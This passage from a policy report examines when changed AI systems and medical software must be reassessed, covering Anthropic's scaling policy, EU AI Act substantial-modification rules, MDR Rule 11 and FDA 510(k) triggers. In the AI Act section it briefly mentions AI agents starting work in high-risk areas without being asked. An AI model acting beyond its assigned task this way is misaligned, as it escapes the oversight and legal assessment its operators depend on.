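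Under version 3, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and what to do in response. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic, then receive the report. They have to approve it only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other developers' systems pose the same risks anyway.

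Outside review offsets this to some degree. The Trust has been able to request a review since April, though Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that it hadn't done so for the August report. Anthropic arranged some reviews anyway. One of them, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic also had the right to redact it but used neither right, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

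Anthropic's decision to withhold a model from general release was one of its most visible acts of caution, but the company said its scaling policy had not required it, according to a comment on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*. Some readers concluded that the policy had failed to stop a dangerous release. The commenter thought it more likely that the model posed specific threats of a kind the policy doesn't cover. On either reading, Anthropic needed judgement to deal with a risk that its written thresholds had missed.

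### A fixed wait of 14 days

In November 2026 Anthropic brought back a uniform rule. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier model for capabilities research (work to make AI more capable), whatever the model's test results. In the same month, Amodei (2026) proposed legal "speed limits" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors by themselves. A legal limit would avoid the main objection to the old commitment because it would also bind competitors.

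The wait has the usual advantages of a plain rule. Staff know about it before they finish a model, and an auditor with access to the logs could check compliance by comparing two dates. It should also slow research only slightly, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If, hypothetically, a new model would speed up their work by 20%, waiting 14 days for it would set them back about three days.

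The benefit depends on what Anthropic does in those two weeks. Staff could run a large set of automated tests, but the outside review of DeepMind's safety case took six people three months. Anthropic would also miss a dangerous tendency that shows up only after weeks of real research work, unless someone keeps looking after the two weeks end.

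## When does European law require a changed AI system to be assessed again?

Anthropic could rewrite its own policy whenever a rule worked badly, but a company that sells an AI system in the European Union can't rewrite the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act combines a fixed rule with case-by-case judgement. A list determines which systems are "high-risk" and must meet a set of requirements. Once such a system is on the market, someone has to decide whether each later change requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements for its class.

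Most of these rules don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. So no court or regulator has had to decide a case about a changed high-risk system, and the best guides are the text of the law, draft guidelines and hypothetical examples.

### A fixed list with exceptions

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes to high-risk status. The first applies when an AI system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under certain EU safety laws and needs an outside conformity assessment. The hospital's assistant would probably fall under this route if the law treats it as a medical device. The second applies to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including education, employment,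 law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

Software that ranks job applicants is on the list, so it is high-risk regardless of who builds it or how well it works. Its provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market, must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. These requirements apply without anyone first having to estimate the size of the hazard.

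Article 6(3) softens the rule. A provider can treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision. The system must do one of four limited jobs:

- carry out a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing a person's assessment
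- prepare material for an assessment that someone else will make

The draft guidelines' examples include classifying documents and reorganising information, according to a summary by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. None of the exceptions applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as performance at work. A tool that ranks applicants almost certainly does this. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exceptions could be narrower than many providers expect.

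Having a person check the output doesn't take a system off the high-risk list either. Under the draft guidelines, human involvement can't change what a system is for, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains, and high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway. This makes a system's classification easy to predict, but it ignores the effect of human checking, which can be large. In the hospital example, dose errors were sixteen times more likely to get through when patients replaced clinicians.

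### Two questions about every later change

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that has at least one of two effects. It either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed. In short:

substantial modification = unplanned AND (compliance affected OR purpose changed)

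Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same organisation goes on using the system. For systems that keep learning after release, changes don't count as substantial if the provider set them out during the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that these changes must still stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

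Suppose a vendor of recruitment software plans to update its model every month with new job applications. It commits to releasing a version only if accuracy stays above 90% and no group's shortlisting rate falls by more than two percentage points (both limits are invented). Versions within these limits need no new assessment. If a version falls outside them, the vendor can no longer rely on its plan and has to ask whether the change affects compliance. The vendor has analysed a range of changes once and turned the result into a rule, which takes more work at the start but less for each update.

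The second effect depends on how the provider described the system. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use", as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Offering the hospital's assistant to patients changes its purpose if the instructions limit it to clinicians, but whether it does so is less clear if they refer only to "healthcare settings".

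It is less clear whether other changes in deployment conditions meet the definition. Removing a human reviewer leaves the system's purpose unchanged but could affect compliance with the human oversight requirement. A hundredfold increase in users may affect neither purpose nor compliance, although the same mild error would occur a hundred times as often.

An older test in the Commission's Blue Guide to EU product rules is closer to ordinary safety analysis. In Schnurr's summary, a modification is substantial if the first risk assessment didn't cover it, it adds a hazard or increases the risk, and the manufacturer therefore needs extra safeguards. The test covers changes in both kind and degree. The Blue Guide also lets manufacturers skip tests on anything the modification didn't affect, so a new conformity assessment can reuse much of the old evidence, just as the hospital could keep its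 estimate for lost backups.

The AI Act's test is whether compliance is "affected", whereas the Blue Guide's is whether risk has increased. Read literally, "affected" could cover an update that makes a system fairer or more accurate. Schnurr argues that routine updates should generally fall outside the definition, because a broad reading would discourage companies from improving their systems. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, published the paper in a series that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Those companies would benefit from a narrow definition, though Schnurr alone is responsible for the conclusions. The argument is still good, since a vendor that has to pay for a full assessment each time it corrects a bias will probably correct fewer of them.

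For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves. A provider therefore decides whether its own change is substantial and, if so, whether the changed system passes. Public authorities can check both decisions afterwards, but they may not know that anything has changed.

### How a user becomes the legal provider

The Act gives most duties to the provider and fewer to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Under Article 25(1), a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

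A company can do the last of these without changing the underlying model. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a tool that sends it a job description and a batch of CVs, and the system returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the model a listed purpose.

The position is less clear if the company offers the chat system to all its staff. Recruiters still rank candidates by hand, but they use the system to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and experience. Schnurr doesn't think the law settles whether this is close enough to recruitment to make the system high-risk. A low threshold would make a great many ordinary employers providers of high-risk systems, while a high one could let a company come to rely on the comparisons without anyone ever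 assessing them. The change also has no obvious date, because it happens through habit rather than a manager's decision. AI agents make this harder still, since they may begin work in a listed area without anyone asking them to.

A new provider may have to produce evidence about a model it didn't build. Where relevant, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the original provider to help by supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. Authorities can fine a company that doesn't cooperate.

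However, the original provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. It can do this in its terms of sale, and a customer that makes the change anyway takes on the provider's obligations without the information it needs to meet them. Article 25(4) separately requires written agreements between high-risk providers and their suppliers, with no such exception. According to Schnurr, it is unclear whether a supplier that has banned high-risk use still owes help under that provision.

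Some deployers also have to reassess a system without becoming its provider. Before using a listed high-risk system, public bodies and certain companies must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights, and they must update the assessment if relevant elements change. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), this duty applies from 2 December 2027, and the Commission is inviting comments on a draft template until 15 January. A city government that buys a recruitment tool would have this duty, but an ordinary retailer generally wouldn't. Changes short of a substantial modification can trigger an update, so the city might have to reassess the tool when its supplier doesn't.

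### One recruitment tool and five changes

Schnurr's main example shows how much the result depends on the first assessment. A retailer buys a high-risk system that screens job applications. The vendor has assessed it for one purpose, ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs against a defined set of competencies.

The retailer's HR department then starts using the system to evaluate existing employees for promotion. It enters performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used to train or validate the model. It also adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos to recommend who fits the job. If the first assessment didn't anticipate these changes, Schnurr considers them likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. If the new feature inferred emotions from employees' faces, a new assessment wouldn't be enough, because the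 Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview.

Schnurr then considers four smaller changes and reaches no conclusion on any of them. But the Act's wording narrows the possible answers for some of them, as the last column of this table suggests.

| Change | Who makes it | What the answer depends on | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotions, new data and video analysis | Retailer | Whether the first assessment anticipated them | Almost certainly substantial |
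| Use for every advertised job | Retailer | Whether the assessed purpose was limited to entry-level jobs | Unclear, but probably substantial if it was |
| Regular retraining on the last 12 months of applications | Retailer | Whether the vendor planned for it and set limits | Not substantial within the plan, otherwise unclear |
| New scoring weights and a lower shortlist cut-off | Retailer | Whether the vendor assessed the full range of settings | Unclear |
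| A newer underlying model | Vendor | Whether the vendor planned for a replacement of this kind | Unclear, but probably substantial if accuracy changes a lot |

The retailer may start using the tool for more job roles, while adding no data or functions and still using it only for external candidates. Schnurr thinks a move from one listed use to another is presumably a substantial modification, but finds the law ambiguous when a company expands within a single listed use. The answer may depend on the vendor's documents. If they specify entry-level retail jobs, using the tool to choose accountants goes beyond the assessed purpose. Compliance could also be in doubt, because nobody has tested whether the tool ranks accountants accurately.

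**Routine retraining** uses the same kind of data as before, but it may slightly change how well the tool performs for different demographic groups. If the vendor planned the retraining and the result stays within the plan's limits, the retailer can keep using the tool. Without a plan, someone has to decide how large a change must be to affect compliance, and the Act gives no figure.

The retailer lowers the cut-off through an interface that the vendor supplied for the purpose, without changing any code or training data. The interface suggests that the vendor foresaw some adjustment, but it doesn't prove that the vendor assessed every setting.

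The effect can be large and hard to classify. In an invented example, 1,000 people from each of two groups apply. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 and an average of 70 in group A and 67 in group B.

| Cut-off | Shortlisted from A | Shortlisted from B | B's rate divided by A's | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 67 | 36 | 0.54 | 3.1 points |
| 70 | 500 | 382 | 0.76 | 11.8 points |

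The lower cut-off makes the tool fairer when measured by the ratio between the two rates, but less fair when measured by the gap between them. Whether the change has harmed compliance could therefore depend on which measure the vendor chose in the first assessment. The shortlist also grows from 103 people to 882. Recruiters who had time to question the tool's ranking may now just accept it, which could weaken human oversight even though the procedure is the same.

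If the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version and predictive accuracy changes significantly, the vendor remains the provider, so no duties move to the retailer. It is unclear how specific a plan must be to qualify for the exemption for planned changes. A vendor that described the tests each replacement has to pass has a strong case. The case would be much weaker if the vendor had written only that it "may update the model from time to time", because almost any change would then count as planned.

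Schnurr notes that providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to define the first assessment, which determines who has to reassess the system later. A broad assessment takes the vendor more work than a narrow one, but it leaves the customer free to make more changes and less likely to become the provider by changing a setting. The examples also assume that a tool is used on its own. Schnurr describes a chain of hospital systems in which a planned update to one may degrade the others, even though no single change is substantial.

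Small updates can also add up. Five updates that each lower one group's shortlisting rate by one percentage point might all count as routine, but together they lower it by five points. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates has amounted to a substantial modification, and weigh the benefit against the extra work. Such a check would be a fixed trigger for a case-by-case reassessment. It would catch gradual drift that an assessor would probably miss by comparing each version only with the previous one.

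### General-purpose models have separate rules

After a change, people can compare the recruitment tool with the purpose for which it was assessed. A general-purpose model has no such purpose, so the Act regulates the model itself and relies more on computing power as a proxy. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and gives its provider extra duties.

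Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model also becomes a model provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. A company that becomes a provider this way has duties only for the modification.

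The one-third indicator is easy to apply, but it measures how much computing a change used, not what the change did. A company can weaken a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it, and giving the model new tools or a million new users takes no training at all. The indicator therefore misses almost every change in deployment conditions, which leaves much of the reassessment to the model's original developer.

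Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice accept broader duties. Its safety chapter requires them to update a model's report when they have reasonable grounds to doubt their safety case. Each company must also send the Commission's AI Office an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market.

The company can skip the six-month update if the model hasn't changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

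A reference model must either have been through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, and the company must have no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. The newer model must meet three conditions to count as similarly safe or safer for a given risk. The company can't foresee a materially different way for the newer model to cause that harm. The newer model scores no higher than the reference model on light tests of the relevant abilities, apart from negligible differences. And the company knows of nothing about the newer model's design, behaviour, tools or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk.

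This is a kind of reassessment by comparison. It saves a lot of work when a company releases many similar models, and it lets the company skip some outside evaluation. The light tests would be good at detecting growth in a known ability. Finding a new kind of hazard depends on the first condition, and therefore on whether someone at the company thinks of that hazard.

Developers reasonably object that fixed reporting dates don't track risk. Staff may have to write a report when nothing important has changed, and the deadline can encourage quick tests over useful ones. Anthropic gave much the same reason in 2024 for testing its models every six months instead of every three. Outside reviewers would also have trouble keeping up, since the review of DeepMind's safety case took three months, half of a six-month interval.

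However, a duty to update a report "on reasonable grounds" applies only once somebody notices the grounds, and a company preparing to launch a product may not look hard for them. With regular deadlines, anyone can check whether a report arrived on time, and the reports cover small changes that nobody considered material individually. The burden looks manageable for the largest developers, because Anthropic now publishes its own Risk Reports every three to six months. The exceptions also remove many of the pointless reports.

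The first exception is the weakest part because a model that hasn't changed may still have new users, and attackers may have found new ways to misuse it. The company still has to update its report if it notices that such developments undermine the safety case, but under the exception it has no deadline for checking. The code would match the risk more closely if it excused a company only when both the model and its deployment conditions had stayed the same.

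The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. Regulators evidently don't have to wait for the next six-month report to ask whether an incident led to a reassessment.

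### The law in late 2026

The July amendments changed the dates but not the wording of the main tests: the definition of a substantial modification, the exceptions in Article 6(3), the three ways to become a provider and the exemption for planned learning. Rules for the uses in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned. Rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

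The Commission's draft guidelines on classification deal only with whether a system is high-risk, not with when a change to it is substantial. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026 and accepted comments until 23 July. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, an article by the software vendor Secure Privacy, but Uuk's news round-up of 24 November doesn't mention a final version. Even once adopted, the guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

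The Commission has to issue guidelines on substantial modification and is preparing separate ones on Article 25. Schnurr recommends that they combine general criteria, such as new functions that create or increase a risk, with lists of changes that do and don't qualify. The guidelines could also sort changes by whether they occur in the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or the organisation's oversight. EU guidance on medical software already uses examples and a flowchart in this way. Lists would make the four unclear recruitment cases more predictable, although Schnurr accepts that some individual judgement will remain.

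Technical standards are late as well. They are meant to turn broad requirements such as "accuracy" into something a company can test. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. Until the others are published, providers have no agreed measure of compliance to use when deciding whether a change affects it.

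Under the amendments, a high-risk system that is on the market before the new dates will come under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Act's preamble treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private retailer could keep using an unchanged recruitment tool indefinitely.

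For these older systems, a significant change triggers all the high-risk requirements, much like a blanket escalation rule. Regulators therefore don't have to deal with every old product on the same day, but vendors have a reason to leave old products unchanged. For example, a vendor that discovers a bias in its tool in 2028 might have to redesign the model to correct it properly, which could bring the tool under the Act for the first time.

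## What happened when Europe raised the risk class of medical software by rule?

If EU law treats the hospital's assistant as a medical device, its risk class determines whether anyone outside the company has to check it before it goes on sale. Most medical software used to be in the lowest class and needed no outside check. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017 and in force for manufacturers from May 2021, moved most of that software into higher classes. As under a blanket escalation rule, manufacturers faced stricter requirements even though neither the products nor their deployment conditions had changed.

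### Who checks the software

EU law sorts medical devices into four classes, which the European Commission describes as low risk (class I), low to medium (IIa), medium to high (IIb) and high (III). According to COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from the trade association for medical imaging and health IT companies, the same general safety requirements apply in every class. The main difference is who checks that a product meets them.

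A manufacturer of class I software does its own assessment, declares that the software complies and starts selling it. From class IIa upwards, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess devices. The notified body audits the company's quality management system and reads a sample of its technical files. In the higher classes, it reads more files and the manufacturer has to report to the authorities more often. With some exceptions, class III devices also need a clinical investigation, which is a study of the device in people.

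For software, the biggest step is therefore usually the first, from class I to class IIa. Unlike the levels in IEC 61508, the classes have no failure rates attached, so nobody can say how much safer a product should become when it moves up a class.

### Rule 11, clause by clause

Under the old directive, most standalone software fell into class I through a catch-all rule for devices that no other rule covered. *A forensic dissection of revised classification Rule 11*, an analysis by the law firm Bristows, notes that this happened even when the software could greatly affect someone's health. The 2017 Regulation added Rule 11 specifically for software, and EU guidance divides the rule into three parts.

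Rule 11a covers software that provides information used to decide on a diagnosis or treatment. This software is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if the decision may lead to surgery or a serious decline in health, and in class III if the decision may lead to death or irreversible harm.

Software that monitors the body's processes, such as breathing, falls under Rule 11b. It also starts in class IIa, and moves to IIb if a change in a vital sign could put the patient in immediate danger.

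Rule 11c puts all other software in class I, but very little software is left. The guidance gives few examples, including software that helps people conceive and an app for people with a communication disorder.

| Product | Old directive | Rule 11 | Reason under Rule 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| App that helps a couple conceive | I | I | Neither 11a nor 11b covers it |
| App that predicts migraines so that users can take medicine early | Usually I | IIa | It guides treatment, but a wrong prediction does little harm |
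| Phone app that checks a mole for skin cancer | Usually I | III on a literal reading | A missed cancer may cause death |

*The first row follows the EU guidance. The other two apply the wording of the rule.*

Rule 11 moves the skin cancer app up three classes and the migraine app up one, so it distinguishes between products more than a rule that adds one level to everything. But it sorts them almost entirely by how bad the outcome could be. Bristows points out that "may cause" covers any possibility, however remote. If one app contributes to a death once in a thousand uses and another once in ten million, a literal reading puts both in class III, even though the first is 10,000 times as risky.

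Companies and notified bodies may read the rule less literally, because the guidance also tells them to consider how much the information matters to the decision. When COCIR checked the EU's device database in April 2026, it found only three class III software products. All three are used to program implanted nerve stimulators and are in class III because of a different rule. The database was incomplete, since registration became mandatory only at the end of May, and makers of the riskiest software may have stayed out of the European market.

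Rule 11 also wouldn't raise the assistant's class when the hospital replaces clinicians with patients as its users, even though that change made dose errors sixteen times more likely to get through in the earlier example. The rule depends on what the information is for, regardless of who reads it. The assistant could recommend a fatal dose of insulin on the ward or at home, so on a literal reading it belongs in class III in both places.

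### What did outside review cost?

The Dutch public health institute RIVM found that a clear majority of the class I products it studied moved to a higher class. Bristows says the "vast majority" of medical software, new and existing, also moved up, but gives no count. Most figures on what happened next cover all kinds of medical devices, so they are only a rough guide to software.

The first problem was a shortage of reviewers. Notified bodies had seen little software under the old directive because companies had certified it themselves. These bodies also had to be approved again under the new Regulation, which took an average of 1,041 days, nearly three years, according to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation* (2025) of the medical device rules. The EU had to extend the deadlines for products already on the market, under certain conditions, to December 2027 for high-risk devices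 and December 2028 for medium-risk ones. By October 2025, 51 notified bodies had been approved, and companies no longer saw capacity as a main problem.

A certificate that covers both the company's quality system and the product usually takes 13 to 24 months. The notified body takes only about half of that time, and the manufacturer takes the rest. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the Commission drafted a 255-day limit on the assessment in December 2025, not counting the time the manufacturer takes to supply missing material.

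Estimates of the cost vary widely depending on what they include. In the Commission's survey, 25 manufacturers reported an average cost of €641,878 for a first quality-system certificate. Notified bodies reported charging an average of €43,417 for the same type of certificate, about 7% as much. The larger figure appears to include staff time, technical documents and clinical data, some of which a class I manufacturer also has to pay for.

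The fees are therefore a better minimum estimate of what the change of class added. A notified body charges on average another €23,469 a year to maintain the certificate. Over five years, the first certificate and four years of maintenance cost about €137,000, or roughly €27,000 a year, not including the company's own work on the review. The fees would be minor for a large manufacturer but could wipe out the profit on a small migraine app. The Commission has since proposed halving them for the smallest companies.

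The European Commission concluded that it could not yet credibly estimate how far the Regulation had reduced the supply of devices, because it had no reliable starting figure and other economic pressures also affected supply. In a 2022 survey by the industry group MedTech Europe, over half of manufacturers said they planned to cut their product ranges, but these were only plans, reported by companies that wanted lighter rules.

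Since January 2025, manufacturers have had to warn authorities before they stop supplying a device if its loss could seriously harm patients. The authorities had received about 40 warnings by the time of the evaluation, and around a third concerned devices with no alternative. The migraine app would probably not appear in this record, since losing it would rarely put anyone in serious danger. Withdrawals of the products for which outside review is hardest to justify can therefore go uncounted, as can products that companies never launch in Europe.

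### What did patients gain?

Nobody appears to have measured how much harm Rule 11 has prevented. The European Commission's *Executive summary of the evaluation* (2025) says the Regulation benefited patients through stronger safety requirements and oversight, but that its compliance costs were disproportionate. According to the full evaluation, it was difficult to tell whether better clinical evidence had made devices safer. Most devices on the market still dated from the old system. Reports of serious incidents rose by more than 20% between 2022 and 2024, but this could reflect better reporting as easily as more harm.

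We can also learn little about software from the scandals that led to the Regulation, which involved breast implants filled with industrial silicone, metal hip joints and surgical mesh. Outside review didn't stop the fraud in the implant case, where the manufacturer used a different silicone from the one a notified body had approved.

Still, there is a good case for raising the class of at least some software. Under the old directive, a company could sell an app for detecting skin cancer after declaring for itself that the app met the requirements. If the app wrongly classifies a mole as harmless, the user may not see a doctor for months, and by then nobody may connect the late diagnosis with the app. Incident reports are a poor way to discover this kind of error, so somebody outside the company needs to examine the evidence before the app goes on sale.

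Notified bodies also often find the evidence they receive incomplete or inaccurate. In the Commission's survey, 71.2% of them said this of more than half of manufacturers' evaluation reports, which set out the evidence on how a device performs. About half of them said it of more than three-quarters of the reports. Notified bodies have an interest in showing that companies need them, and a poor report doesn't prove that a device is unsafe. But these manufacturers knew that an outside expert would read their reports, and companies that don't expect an outside review are unlikely to do better.

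### The missing bottom step

The strongest evidence that Rule 11 is over-conservative comes from comparing it with the framework it was modelled on. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators that includes the EU, published that framework in 2014. It rates software by the patient's situation (critical, serious or non-serious) and by the role of the information the software provides. Software may treat or diagnose a condition directly, "drive" clinical management by guiding the next test or treatment (for example, by sorting patients by urgency), or only "inform" clinical management, which means that nobody is likely to act on the information straight away.

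GAIA, a German maker of digital treatments, sets out the resulting grid of classes in *Urgent technical adjustment to MDR Annex VIII, Rule 11* (2026), a letter to Germany's health ministry. Bristows reaches the same classes for the current rule.

| Patient's situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
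| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa (international framework: I) |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa (international framework: I) | IIa (international framework: I) |

Six of the nine boxes are in class IIa, and three of those six would be in class I if the EU had fully followed the international framework. COCIR lists migraine prediction as an example of software for a non-serious situation, so the migraine app is probably in one of those three boxes. Its maker needs a notified body because Rule 11 has no lower class for software that guides treatment, even when a mistake would do little harm. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that the Commission's own evaluation found "unnecessary up-classification" of tools that contribute only indirectly to clinical decisions.

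The framework is still a fixed rule, though a more detailed one, and following it would not have required a fresh analysis of each product's hazards. It would have kept outside review for the skin cancer app without requiring it for the migraine app. The European experience is therefore evidence against coarse escalation rules more than against escalation rules in general. The framework would still be too cautious for some products, because neither scale measures how likely the harm is.

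The burden also depends on what each class requires. In *Cost-savings* (2025), a paper published with its proposal to amend the Regulation, the European Commission could not reliably quantify the savings from moving products to lower classes. But it expects savings of about €1.1 billion a year from ending the routine yearly sampling of technical files for many devices and having notified bodies review files only when they have a reason. This suggests that a regulator can cut a lot of low-value work without changing any product's class.

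### A proposal that may not lower any classes

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a new Rule 11. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* that the Commission aimed to match classes more closely to clinical risk and avoid raising the class of software that has little effect on patients. The draft makes class I the default and lists exceptions based on the international framework.

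Some lawyers expect this to help. Baker McKenzie thinks the draft would allow software to be in class I, including many apps that patients use to manage their own conditions. Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* (2026) describes a proposal that would put software in class I unless it informs or drives clinical management in a serious or critical situation. An AI product that dropped to class I might also stop being high-risk under the AI Act.

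Bristows expects no software within the rule's scope to move to a lower class. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* likewise concludes that almost all medical software would stay in class IIa or above. The text supports them, because its exception for class IIa includes software for "a non-serious situation", a clause that Simmons & Simmons' summary leaves out. With that clause, the exceptions cover all nine boxes of the grid, so the default applies to almost nothing.

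The exceptions also overlap. Software that only informs a doctor about a critical illness fits the clause for class IIa, but it may also fit the clause for class III. COCIR notes that when a product fits several clauses, the highest class applies. A literal reader could therefore put some products in a higher class than the grid suggests.

This looks more like a drafting mistake than a policy. Nada Alkhayat, a Commission policy officer, told a conference that it was "very complicated to take a matrix and try to turn it into words" and asked for suggestions. GAIA has suggested a version that would restore class I in all three disputed boxes. GAIA sells the kind of software that could benefit, but its version matches the Commission's stated aim.

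COCIR's main complaint is that the terms "inform" and "drive" are too vague. Their definitions overlap, and much software gives a single conclusion instead of the list of options that "inform" seems to require. The distinction rarely matters much now, because both kinds of software usually need a notified body. If class I became a real possibility, the manufacturer's choice of verb in describing its product could decide whether the product needs outside review.

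The draft also replaces "may cause" with "with a risk of causing". This could bring probability back into the rule, since risk normally includes likelihood. But COCIR objects that the draft leaves unclear whether the risk has to come from the software's output, the disease or the wider situation. Bristows adds that even a very unlikely harm is arguably a "risk".

A rule that draws finer distinctions may therefore be less predictable than the blunt one it replaces. National authorities in nine countries reported only 23 decisions on disputes over a medical device's class under the Regulation, compared with 167 reported by eleven countries under the old directives between 2014 and 2021. These figures cover all devices, and the European Commission warns that fewer disputes don't prove greater legal certainty. Still, companies have less reason to dispute a classification when the rule puts nearly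 all software in class IIa.

### Basing the class on who reads the output

COCIR would drop "inform" and "drive" and ask whether a health professional oversees the software. Without oversight, software for critical situations would be class III and software for serious ones IIb. With oversight, both would be IIa. Software for non-serious situations would be class I with or without oversight.

Under this version, the hospital's launch would raise the assistant's class. The assistant would be in class IIa while a clinician read every draft, even for insulin, and would move to class III once patients read the answers without a clinician checking them. The manufacturer could work out the new class from this change in deployment conditions, without estimating how many errors patients catch.

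The weak point is COCIR's definition of oversight, which includes a doctor who approves each dose but also one who only monitors the software's performance over time, for example on a dashboard. The assistant could stay in class IIa under the second kind of oversight, even though a dashboard that might show a drop in accuracy next month would not stop a patient from injecting the wrong dose tonight. COCIR does insist that oversight must be "real and effective", but the rule would work only if regulators enforced that strictly. COCIR's members also have a commercial interest in the change, because much of the software that hospitals buy would need no more than class IIa.

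Parliament and the EU's member states still have to agree on the Commission's proposal before it becomes law, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) listed it as unfinished in March 2026. Simmons & Simmons expected adoption by that summer but said it could come as late as the third quarter of 2027. According to Baker McKenzie, the Commission expects adoption by the second quarter of 2027, and most changes would apply about six months later.

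On the Commission's timetable, a new Rule 11 would take effect around the end of 2027. Until then, the maker of a new migraine app must either start a certification that may take two years and that a corrected rule might make unnecessary, or keep the app off the European market and wait for a correction that may never happen.

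## How do device, nuclear and aviation regulators judge a single change?

Europe's Rule 11 moved a whole category of software into higher classes. American regulators more often have to decide whether a single change to an approved product needs a new review. The FDA does this for medical devices, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for power plants and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for aircraft. All three agencies define the trigger in advance, but someone still has to judge whether a particular change meets it. For devices and nuclear plants, the company making the change usually makes that judgment first.

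### The FDA's test for a changed device

Many medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), the manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in intended use. The manufacturer can't sell the changed version until the FDA clears it.

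Manufacturers and the FDA have sometimes disagreed about what "significantly" and "major" mean. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) therefore turns the test into a series of questions. A change made only to strengthen cybersecurity, or only to bring the software back to its cleared specification, usually needs nothing more than a record in the manufacturer's files. For any other change, the manufacturer looks for three things:

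- a new or altered hazard that could cause serious injury and that the cleared device doesn't already control
- a new or altered safeguard that is necessary to prevent serious injury
- a possible significant effect on how well the device does its clinical job

If the manufacturer finds any of them, it probably needs a new 510(k). In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer adds a measurement to a brain activity monitor. The change needs a submission because an error in the new calculation could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis, and nothing in the cleared device guards against that error. Removing a measurement that customers never use creates no new hazard.

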